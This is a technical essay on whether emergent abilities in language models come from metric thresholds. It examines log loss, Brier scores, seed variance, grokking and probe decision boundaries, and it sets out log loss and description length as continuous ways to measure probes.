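Log loss on the correct answer seems a natural way to avoid thresholds. Wei and colleagues measured it on six BIG-Bench tasks with emergent abilities and found that it improved even among small models whose scores on the usual metrics stayed near chance. On a multiple-choice question, however, log loss can improve without the model getting any better at choosing.

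Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 0.05 and spreads the rest over other words. A larger model has learned to answer with one of the four letters and gives each of them 0.24. The log loss on the correct letter falls from 3.0 to 1.4, but accuracy stays at chance because the choice between letters depends on the probability of the correct one relative to the others.

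An earlier study by Xia and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option and found smooth improvement on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. It also found that the wrong options became more probable during training, and that the probabilities of correct and wrong options diverged only near the end. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a smooth curve for the correct option is therefore compatible with a late change in the model's ability to tell the options apart.

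They raise a related problem with the Brier score. Their version adds up the squared errors over all four options, so a model that always gives A a probability of 1 scores 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so the improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 does not reflect ability. They apply this to LaMDA's Brier scores, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues divided them by the number of options. On the four tasks shown, guessing would then score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16, and only the largest model does better. On this reading, the smooth curves mostly show smaller models approaching chance, before the largest passes it.

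In the OPT and Pythia model families, loss can improve while accuracy barely changes. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested both families on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. Across OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, log loss fell by 31%, from about 3.1 to 2.1, while accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%. On arithmetic problems, loss fell by a similar 27%, but accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

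Marín concludes that the larger models have learned to give wrong answers confidently, but there is a simpler possible explanation. A model that gave each of the four options a probability of 0.25 would have a log loss of 1.39, so even the largest model, at 2.1, does worse than an even guess. The fall from 3.1 to 2.1 could come from learning that the answer is a letter, as in the example above. Telling the two explanations apart would require the probabilities of the wrong options. The accuracy is also not clearly below chance, since with 250 questions a score of 20% is only about two standard errors from 25%. Another experiment in the same paper starts from MMLU accuracies of 44% and 50% for two OPT models, and Marín does not explain the difference. The result illustrates that loss and accuracy need not improve together, but it is not a reliable measure of how far they diverge.

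### A bend that survives continuous metrics

Du and colleagues also trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, which is the average log loss on the text that the model learns from, instead of model size. Checkpoints from all three models fell on nearly the same curve for each dataset. A small model with a long training run did about as well as a larger one with a shorter run when their losses were equal.

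On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), performance stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then improved. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues compared three scores: accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The trend in all three changed at the same loss. The Brier score had been falling before that point, but only towards 0.75, the value for giving every option equal probability. A threshold in the metric cannot explain a change that also appears in the two continuous scores.

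This is the best evidence against a pure metric explanation, but it supports a narrower claim than sudden emergence. Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually after the turning point, so their curves bend upward from a flat line but do not jump. A forecast that extends the flat part would still fail, which was Wei and colleagues' main concern. Du and colleagues report only exact match for the two mathematics datasets, so the flat start there could still be an effect of the metric.

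It is also unclear what the models learn at the bend. They might learn how to answer multiple-choice questions, in which case their knowledge of law or chemistry could have been improving all along without showing in their scores. Performance on RACE, a reading-comprehension test with a similar format, improved from the beginning, which counts against this explanation. Du and colleagues suggest that the four datasets on which improvement came late are harder. The loss value of 2.2 applies only to their set-up, because pre-training loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

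### Luck in the training run

Nearly all scaling curves use one trained model per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per size. At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had failed, and few scored in between.

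The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful runs, defined as those above 20% accuracy, mostly grew gradually over the same range. A curve based on one seed per size could therefore look sudden or smooth, depending on which models happened to succeed. If the chance of success were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes, a researcher who trained one model at each size would have a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, at a size determined by luck.

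Exact match over 40 digits is the kind of metric that Schaeffer and colleagues warn about, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous error. For each problem they took the highest log loss on any token of the answer, then averaged over problems. The runs still fell into two groups, and the successful group appeared abruptly once models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. No run succeeded below that capacity, which is a real threshold in the model. The threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so locating it by the jump in a typical scaling curve would have put it in the wrong place.

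They found the same pattern in larger models, though with a less natural set-up. Training many language models from scratch costs too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the 80 runs of the smaller model split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at 25% or above. All runs of the larger model scored around chance or better. The distribution of log loss on the answers also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). In some conditions, log loss separated groups of poor models that had similar accuracy.

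The group near 0% had failed to produce a valid option letter, so much of this split reflects answer format rather than knowledge. Repairing a damaged model may also differ from ordinary training. But the addition models learned from scratch, as did another set of small models trained to turn statements into questions. Most of the six-layer models in that set applied the correct grammatical rule every time, while some always applied a wrong one. These results are evidence against the claim that a continuous metric will always turn two outcomes into a smooth range.

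### What a smooth average can hide

A jump in exact-match or multiple-choice accuracy is weak evidence that anything sudden happened inside the model, because steady improvement can produce the same curve. The evidence is stronger if the jump also appears in a continuous score that compares the correct answer with the wrong ones, on a test large enough to measure small models' accuracy, and in repeated training runs. Probes may need the same checks, depending on which of their scores contain thresholds.

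A smooth curve is also weak evidence that nothing sudden happened, because averages can hide jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss Michaud and colleagues' hypothesis that language models learn many separate subtasks, each of which a model either has or lacks. Suppose a test covers 1,000 facts, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 before it learns a fact and 0.9 afterwards. If each doubling in size adds 100 facts, the average log loss falls by 0.22 and accuracy rises by 10 points per doubling. Both curves are straight lines, even though the models learn each fact in one jump.

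Averaging over models can also hide sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But the data combined many architectures and training recipes, so jumps at different sizes in different families would blur into a gradual rise. In a more controlled study, Gu and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a critical model size or share of biographies, models memorised almost none of the facts, and the transition also appeared in log loss. Because the invented facts formed a separate set, the researchers could measure them without averaging in everything else the model was learning.

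## Where thresholds enter probing results

A probe usually predicts one label per item, so its accuracy does not depend on multiplying per-token probabilities, which is what makes exact match jump. Probe accuracy still has one threshold, the probe's decision boundary. As with multiple-choice questions, accuracy jumps only if many items cross that boundary at about the same model size.

### How items cross the boundary

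An item's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary. For a linear probe, with the two labels coded as y = +1 and y = −1,

margin = y × (w·x + b)

The true statement about Toronto had a weighted sum of −0.4, so its margin was −0.4. Accuracy is the share of test items with a margin above zero.

In two hypothetical test sets of ten items each, every margin grows by 1 with each step up in model size. In both sets, five items start on the correct side, with margins from 0.5 to 4.5. The other five start at −4.5, −3.5, −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5 in the spread set, and between −2.7 and −2.3 in the bunched set.

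| Model | Average margin, both sets | Accuracy, spread set | Accuracy, bunched set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 6 (largest) | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The same steady growth in margins gives a straight line in one set and a single step in the other.

Real margins are usually closer to those in the spread set. Under the two-normal model, accuracy never rises by more than 0.2 per unit of separation. A rise of 0.3 in accuracy between neighbouring model sizes therefore means the separation grew by at least 1.5 units. That would be a large change in what the probe can read, and the decision boundary alone could not produce it.

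Margins are more likely to bunch when test items are variations on one another. For example, if the margins of the encoded requests in Wu and Wei's jailbreak data grew together, a probe that had been guessing on those requests could go from an overall accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 within a narrow range of model sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes an extreme case in which the probability of the correct class rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example, but accuracy can still be zero if a wrong class stays slightly more probable. This can only happen if every item is just short of the boundary. If the probabilities varied widely around 0.45, many of the items would already be correct.

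### A linear model with an exact answer

A similar jump can occur while a network trains. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new examples for a long time, then improves, often abruptly. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, reproduced this in a model simple enough to solve analytically. A fixed linear map, the teacher, turns random normal inputs into target numbers, and a second linear map, the student, learns to match them by gradient descent on the mean squared error. Numerical predictions have no natural division into right and wrong, so they count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε.

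With one output number, the student's errors on new inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance L, the test loss. Accuracy therefore depends only on the ratio of ε to L:

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

Here erf is the error function, and erf(z/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within z of zero. With several outputs, a prediction counts as correct if its mean squared error across the outputs is below ε. The table applies the formulas for one output and for 50.

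| Test loss | Accuracy, 1 output | Accuracy, 50 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × ε | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 × ε | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 1 × ε | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 × ε | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 × ε | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one output, some items have much larger errors than others, so they cross the threshold at different times. With 50 outputs, each item's error is an average of 50 numbers and is nearly the same for every item. The items therefore cross the threshold at almost the same time, and accuracy rises from zero to one while the loss falls by a factor of four.

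Late in training, the loss shrinks roughly exponentially both before and after accuracy jumps, with no change at the threshold. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from how accuracy is defined and does not mark a change from memorising to understanding. Their simulations matched the equations, including for small two-layer networks.

The delay between training accuracy and test accuracy is partly real, however. Let λ be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For λ below 1, the test loss ends up larger than the training loss by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)², which is about 380 when λ is 0.9. For small ε, test accuracy reaches 95% later than training accuracy by about

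delay = log(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

training steps, where η is the learning rate. This is nearly 80 times as long at λ = 0.9 as at λ = 0.5. The threshold makes the lag look like a sudden event, but anyone who plotted the two losses would also see a lag.

Later work has shown that the delay does not need an accuracy threshold. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the squared error on new data can stay high long after the training error has become small. They also proved that weakening the penalty can make this delay arbitrarily long. Their proof covers more kinds of data than the normally distributed inputs that Levi and colleagues assumed. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no network.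 *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) extends the analysis to logistic regression, the usual classifier for probes.

Larger models have longer activation vectors, so λ rises with model size when the number of labels is fixed. A probe that stops after a fixed number of training steps may therefore be further from its final score on some models than on others. The delay formula cannot be used to estimate the size of this effect because real activations are very different from independent normal inputs. Fitting every probe to convergence should avoid most of the effect.

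### Cut-offs applied to the scores

Sharper steps come from what researchers do with a probe's score afterwards. A common example is a cut-off above which they call a property "encoded". Suppose the separation doubles with every tenfold increase in model size:

| Parameters | Separation d′ | Accuracy | Encoded, cut-off 0.8 | Encoded, cut-off 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.25 | 0.55 | no | no |
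| 100 million | 0.5 | 0.60 | no | no |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.69 | no | yes |
| 10 billion | 2 | 0.84 | yes | yes |
| 100 billion | 4 | 0.98 | yes | yes |

The property seems to appear at about 5.6 billion parameters with a cut-off of 0.8, but at about 420 million with a cut-off of 0.65. The activations are the same in both cases, and neither size marks a real threshold in the models.

A significance test also sets a cut-off, which depends on the number of test items. With 100 items, accuracy must reach about 0.58 to beat chance at the 5% level (one-sided), so the probe on the 10-million-parameter model usually fails. With 1,000 items, 0.53 is enough and the probe usually passes. A researcher using the smaller test set might therefore report "no evidence of the property below 100 million parameters" only because there were too few items to detect it.

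Counting passed tests can make many small changes look like one large one. Suppose ten grammar tests score between 0.53 and 0.54 on a small model and between 0.56 and 0.57 on a larger one. With a pass mark of 0.55, the count goes from zero to ten, although average accuracy rises by only about 3 percentage points. If all ten scores rise to 0.95 on an even larger model, the count stays at ten.

Some probes label every word in a sentence, for instance with its part of speech. If a sentence counts as correct only when every label is right, and errors are independent, sentence accuracy is again per-word accuracy raised to the power L, where L is the number of words. For 20-word sentences, raising per-word accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 raises sentence accuracy from 0.12 to 0.82, so a 9-point gain per word becomes a 70-point gain per sentence.

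Researchers also look for an onset, the first model size or checkpoint at which a score passes a threshold. Noise can make the onset appear too early. A probe that has learned nothing, tested at ten checkpoints with new test items each time, has a 40% chance of passing a 5% significance threshold at least once. Requiring two checkpoints in a row above the threshold cuts this chance to about 2%.

Onsets are hard to compare between curves that end at different heights. Suppose a probe's accuracy climbs from 0.17 to 0.97 during training, while the accuracy of the model's own answers climbs from 0.17 to 0.61. Both curves complete a quarter of their rise by step 4,000 and half by step 8,000. With a threshold of 0.37, the probe's onset is at step 4,000 and the model's is close to step 8,000. The two curves rise at the same pace relative to their final heights, but a reader could mistake the gap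 between onsets for evidence that the model represents the answer long before using it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared onsets of this kind in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a separate implementation of their binding experiment. Over training, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, and the accuracy of the model's own answers reached 0.610. The ratio of the two onsets, measured in training steps, was about 1.15 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.63), so they found no clear difference. The probe was also already above the guessing rate at the first public checkpoint, so its true onset came too early to measure with these checkpoints. They therefore base their claims on the slope and final level of the curves.

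Testing too few model sizes can have the same effect as a cut-off. If the table above included only the models with 100 million and 10 billion parameters, it would show accuracies of 0.60 and 0.84. Those two points are equally consistent with a gradual rise, a step at 200 million parameters, and a step at 8 billion.

Rules about which results to report can shorten the range further. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) measured probe accuracy on the trials that the model got wrong in an eight-pair version of the binding task. They decided in advance to exclude any model with fewer than 30 expected wrong trials, a sensible precaution against noisy estimates. But Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of trials correctly, which left only about 4 wrong trials in a test set of 200, so the curve for Qwen2.5 ends at 7 billion parameters.

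### Counting passed grammar tests

Li and Kim compare 25 models by counting how many datasets each one passes. For the main result, they trained each probe on sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. They repeated this 100 times with different training sentences, and another 100 times with shuffled labels. A model passed a dataset if its real probes were significantly more accurate than those trained on shuffled labels and their mean accuracy was at least 5 points higher.

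With 100 runs on each side, even a small difference is likely to be significant, so the 5-point rule probably decides most cases. Li and Kim based it on a control experiment in which they probed each sentence just before the word that makes it ungrammatical, when there is nothing yet to detect. The control scores ranged from 2.62 points below those of the shuffled probes to 1.65 points above them. A 5-point margin is a cautious guard against false positives, but a probe needs an accuracy of only about 0.55, or a separation of 0.25, to pass.

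The lowest and highest success rates, 13.4% for Pythia-14m and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, correspond to 9 and 63 datasets. The gap in accuracy is much smaller. In a later experiment with five of the strongest models, successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy. If successful probes on Qwen3-14B do about as well and the failed datasets average 50%, its overall accuracy is around 66%. The same assumptions give 51% or 52% for Pythia-14m. By these estimates, the success rate rises by about 81 points and average accuracy by about 14. The probe on Qwen3-14B probably misclassifies about one sentence in three, but a reader could take 94% to mean that the model's activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences almost perfectly.

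Every model except Pythia-14m passes at least 27 datasets. Within the Pythia family, the count therefore at least triples between 14 million and 70 million parameters. Probe scores could have improved substantially, or the scores on 18 datasets could have risen only from 0.54 to 0.56.

Li and Kim also plot average accuracy over all datasets and over only the successful ones. The average over successes removes the datasets stuck at 50%, but it has a selection problem because different models can succeed on different datasets. Suppose three datasets score 0.70, 0.54 and 0.54 on a small model, and 0.72, 0.56 and 0.56 on a larger one. Every dataset improves by 2 points, but the average over successes falls from 0.70 to 0.61 because the two lower-scoring datasets now just pass the threshold and are included.

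Selection may also have affected their comparison of token positions. Probes on the final token passed more often than probes on the word where the sentence becomes ungrammatical, but among the probes that passed, those on the final token were less accurate on average.

In the main experiment, however, accuracy among successes rises with model size, even though newly passing datasets pull it down. This rise is better evidence of improvement than the number of passing datasets. More evidence comes from the share of sentence pairs that the probe ranks correctly, which involves neither a pass mark nor a decision boundary. In small models, this share was up to 13.4 points below the share ranked correctly by the model's own sentence probabilities, while in large models it was up to 6.9 points above. The difference between the two shares had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of model size.

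The decision boundary is a separate problem because Li and Kim set it on one set of sentences and apply it to others. Suppose that on some BLiMP dataset, the probe scores average 1.5 for ungrammatical sentences and 3.5 for grammatical ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. With the boundary at zero, accuracy is 0.53 and the model fails the dataset. With the boundary at 2.5, accuracy would be 0.84. A small model could fail a dataset because its scores are shifted relative to the boundary, even if they separate the sentences well. Li and Kim subtract the average activation of each token type before probing, which should reduce such shifts but may not remove them.

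The paper's results are good evidence that larger models tend to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better. They cannot show whether sensitivity to any particular rule appears suddenly, because the paper gives per-dataset accuracies only as plots for a few models, and most of the comparison mixes model families. A better test would plot accuracy across the nine Pythia sizes separately for each of the 67 datasets, which would show whether accuracy on each one passes the mark suddenly or gradually.

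### The jump and plateau in binding probes

Ravulapalli and Chadha found their jump and plateau on Pythia with six pairs per text, which gives a guessing rate of 0.167. In a second Pythia series, part of their earlier results, Ravulapalli and colleagues listed eight entities with a task for each, which gives a guessing rate of 0.125. They chose the layer for each model on held-out data. They then kept each list fixed and asked about every entity in turn, so a probe that only detected which tasks were in the text, or which came last, would score 0.125.

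| Pythia model | Probe, six pairs, middle layer | Probe, eight pairs, chosen layer | Model's own answers, eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | near 0.167 | not tested | not tested |
| 410 million | near 0.167 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 billion | 0.65–0.71 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.65–0.71 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 2.8 billion | left out | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.65–0.71 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

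(Ravulapalli and Chadha left out the 2.8-billion model because some of its published checkpoints had duplicate weights.)

The low score at 410 million parameters is the most reliable part of the pattern. It appears with a fixed middle layer and with a chosen one, and in another series of checkpoints the probe stayed between 0.058 and 0.150 throughout training. Above that size, the two series differ. With eight pairs, most of the rise comes between 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, and the score falls by almost half between 2.8 and 6.9 billion. Scores from the three random seeds are close at each size, so noise in the trials does not explain the fall. On the same test, the Qwen2.5 models score 0.16, 0.54, 0.34, 0.52 and 0.98 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is not a clean jump and plateau either.

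The fall at 6.9 billion parameters has at least two possible explanations. The probes may have overfit, since each final probe had 400 training trials for 25 possible tasks, or about 16 per task, and longer activation vectors make it easier to overfit so few examples. But the model's own answers, which do not depend on a probe, also got worse, from 0.37 to 0.23. The larger model may handle this artificial text less well, since random tokens separate the list from the question.

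In the six-pair series, choosing the top-scoring task probably does not create the jump by itself. If the six tasks' scores vary independently and normally, accuracy rises gradually with the correct task's average lead over the others. It is 0.17 with no lead, 0.29 with a lead of 0.5 standard deviations, 0.45 with 1, 0.61 with 1.5 and 0.76 with 2. Accuracies of 0.65 to 0.71 need a lead of about 1.6 to 1.8. To produce the jump, the lead would have to grow from almost zero to a substantial size between 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

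The exception is a bunched case, in which the same wrong task, such as the last in the list, narrowly beats the correct one on most trials. Ravulapalli and Chadha publish related figures for the scores of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. When the model answered wrongly, the correct task ranked second in 12 of 232 cases early in training and in 43 of 193 at the end. Most of the model's errors were therefore not near misses, but these figures don't cover the probe's scores.

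Even if the activations do change substantially between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the data cannot show how abruptly, because no Pythia model lies between those sizes. *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the family, describes models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each, so researchers can follow one model's training closely. The two models differ in depth and width as well as size. The smaller one has 24 layers and the larger one only 16, so the larger one must have wider layers and give the probe longer activation vectors.

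The separate implementation, which chose its layer once using held-out trials, reached 0.972 on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so a probe can score far above 0.7 on that model. The larger models may plateau between 0.65 and 0.71 because they were probed at a fixed middle layer. If so, the plateau is weak evidence about whether binding improves with size.

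## Log loss and description length as continuous measures of a probe

Unlike accuracy, log loss can reflect a change in any item's score, even if the item is far from the decision boundary. A probe's log loss also avoids a problem with multiple-choice questions, where a language model's loss can fall merely because the model has learned to answer with a letter. A probe divides all its probability among the labels, so its loss falls only if the correct labels gain probability from the others.

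### What log loss adds to accuracy

Suppose three probes, each trained on a different model, classify 98% of test items correctly. The two labels are equally common. Each probe assigns one fixed probability to the correct label on every item it gets right and another on every item it gets wrong.

| Probe | Probability of the correct label, items it gets right | Probability of the correct label, items it gets wrong | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) |
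|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

Probe A's log loss is 0.98 × 0.105 + 0.02 × 0.916 = 0.12 nats, where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Probes A and B have the same accuracy, but B's loss is about a quarter of A's.

Probe C is as confident as B on the items it gets right, yet its loss is higher than A's. Each mistake has a loss of 6.9 nats, so the 2% of items it gets wrong account for 93% of its total loss. A few confident mistakes can outweigh an improvement on all the other items.

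### The share of label entropy removed

A loss of 0.5 nats is poor on a task with two labels and good on a task with 45. To compare them, divide the loss by the entropy of the labels, which is the loss of a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts the label frequencies:

share of entropy removed = 1 − log loss / H(Y), where H(Y) = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the frequency of label k. If labels are equally common, the entropy is 0.69 nats for two labels and 3.81 nats for 45. A probe with a loss of 0.5 nats therefore removes 28% of the entropy with two labels and 87% with 45. Probes A, B and C remove 82%, 96% and 79%.

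The baseline loss depends on the actual label frequencies. If 90% of statements are true, the label entropy is only 0.33 nats, so a probe with a loss of 0.33 has learned nothing from the activations, even though its loss is well below the 0.69 of an even guess.

The difference between the entropy and the loss is closely related to a quantity that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define. They start from a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information that X carries about Y is

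I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in the family can reach with X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

The restriction to a family makes the quantity suitable for comparing models. Computation on a text cannot increase its mutual information with a label, so a large model's activations cannot contain more information about the label than the text does. They can, however, contain more usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Similarly, a larger model may convert information already in the text into a form that a linear probe can use.

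A probe fitted to a limited number of labels usually has a higher expected loss than the best probe in its family, so the measured value tends to underestimate the usable information. It can be negative if the fitted probe predicts worse than the label frequencies alone would. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single items, which can also be negative. For probe C, this single-item value is +0.68 nats on each item the probe gets right and −6.2 nats on each mistake, so one mistake cancels the gain from nine correct items.

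### Description length

Two probes can reach the same final loss even though one needed far more labels or a more complicated rule. Voita and Titov proposed description length in 2020 to measure both this effort and the quality of the result. They imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

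If the sender and receiver already had the same trained probe, the description length would be the probe's log loss in bits, summed over all items. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the description length must also account for it. Voita and Titov consider two ways to do this.

In the variational code, the sender transmits the probe's weights and then the labels. Both parties agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a distribution β in place of a single value for each weight:

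description length = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p(correct label)]

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far β has moved from the prior. A weight that needs little precision takes few bits to send. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours weights near zero, so training also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need.

The online code never transmits the weights. The sender first transmits the labels of t₁ items at log₂ K bits each, with no probe. Both parties train the same probe on those items, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

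description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels of items t_i + 1 to t_{i+1})

Here p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i items, and the sum runs over the blocks after the first. The table shows an invented example with 800 items and two labels.

| Items sent | Probe trained on | Small model (bits) | Large model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 90 | 50 |
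| 201–400 | first 200 | 120 | 60 |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | | 430 | 330 |

In the last block, both probes have a loss of 0.3 bits per item, so a comparison at 400 labels would show no difference. The large model's code is shorter because its probe reached that loss with half as many labels.

On a plot of loss per item against the number of training items, each block is a rectangle whose width is the number of items in the block and whose height is the loss per item. The description length is the total area of the rectangles. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) defines the average description length over random datasets as the area under this learning curve, from zero to the size of the dataset.

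### Part-of-speech tags and random labels

For their main test, Voita and Titov trained probes on about 950,000 words to predict part of speech from the layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo's embedding layer (layer 0) represents each word without its context, and the two layers above it take context into account.

They also used a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Each distinct word gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task "selectivity".

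| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Online code, real tags (kbits) | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, random tags (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 173 | 96.3% | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 96 | 91.9% | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 115 | 89.4% | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but encoding the random tags took nearly twice as many bits. At layer 1, it took more than five times as many. The size of the probe after training with the variational code helps explain the difference. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. At layer 1, training left 55 and 35 neurons for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

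Layers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, and which one scores higher depends on the random seed. Layer 1 led 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and layer 2 led 97.48% to 97.38% with another. Their description lengths stayed well apart across five seeds.

Part of description length's advantage over accuracy comes from the scale. At layer 1, the probe makes 3.2 times as many errors on random tags as on real ones, but this is easy to overlook when the results are given as accuracies of 91.9% and 97.5%. In a separate test, Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with a version whose weights above the embedding layer were random. For part of speech at layer 1, the random version needed 1.5 times as many bits (294 kbits against 192) but made almost twice as many errors (4.3% against 2.2%). Here, the ratio of error rates separates the two versions more clearly than the ratio of description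 lengths.

The two codes mostly agree, but they disagree on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the variational code was shorter for the random version than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kbits), while the online code was longer for the random version (65 against 55 kbits). Voita and Titov note that earlier work on images had found variational codes much too long. The online code is also easier to use because it needs only ordinary probe training.

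*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning (2026)* compared online code estimates with known description lengths, using fine-tuned models instead of probes. The labels came from five random sources containing 4 to 512 bits. The estimates ranked the sources correctly but were 1.1 to 3.5 times the true length. This error matters less when comparing models if it is similar for all of them.

### Uses across model sizes and checkpoints

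Published comparisons across model sizes still mostly report accuracy or AUROC, as Li and Kim, and Wu and Wei, do. An exception is *PolyPythias*, for which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. They used the variational code to probe many checkpoints on seven tasks, from part of speech to sentiment. Each probe's input was a weighted average of all layers, with the weights learned during probe training, so they did not have to choose a layer.

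They report macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that counts every class equally, and a codelength ratio, which divides the description length for a trained model by that for the same model before training, so lower is better. Both measures began to improve at around step 1,000 of training and levelled off at around step 10,000. Scores for the smallest models later worsened on some tasks. Because the codelength ratio is continuous and improved over the same steps as macro-F1, these curves give no reason to think that macro-F1 created a false jump.

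Macro-F1 and codelength agree less well across model sizes. Macro-F1 improved with model size on all kinds of task. The final codelength ratio was 5 to 10 points lower in larger models on tasks that involve meaning, such as recognising names, but about the same at every size on syntactic tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging.

The representations may have kept improving despite the syntactic result, because the ratio compares each model with its own untrained version, and a wider untrained model may already be easier to probe. If the description length falls after training from 100 to 40 kbits in a small model and from 75 to 30 in a larger one, the ratio is 0.4 in both, although the larger model's final code is a quarter shorter. A wider model also needs a probe with more weights, which may lengthen the variational code. Plotting the description lengths themselves, in bits per label, would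 help separate these effects.

Control tasks can also reveal changes during training that accuracy doesn't show. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's inflection (such as past tense or plural) and its dictionary form. In checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on inflection started high and hardly rose, while selectivity rose quickly over the first few checkpoints and then levelled off.

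However, selectivity also has a ceiling, since it cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy on the control task. If a wider model lets the probe memorise random labels better, raising control accuracy from 0.4 to 0.6, selectivity on a task with 0.98 accuracy falls from 0.58 to 0.38, even though the property is just as easy to read.

### The number of labels can change the ranking

Description length depends on how many items the code covers. Whitney and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test on ELMo with different amounts of data. Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 words, but with 474,838 words its code was 1.8 times as long as layer 1's, which was then the shortest. Description length is the area under the learning curve, and the late part of the curve accounts for more of that area as the dataset grows.

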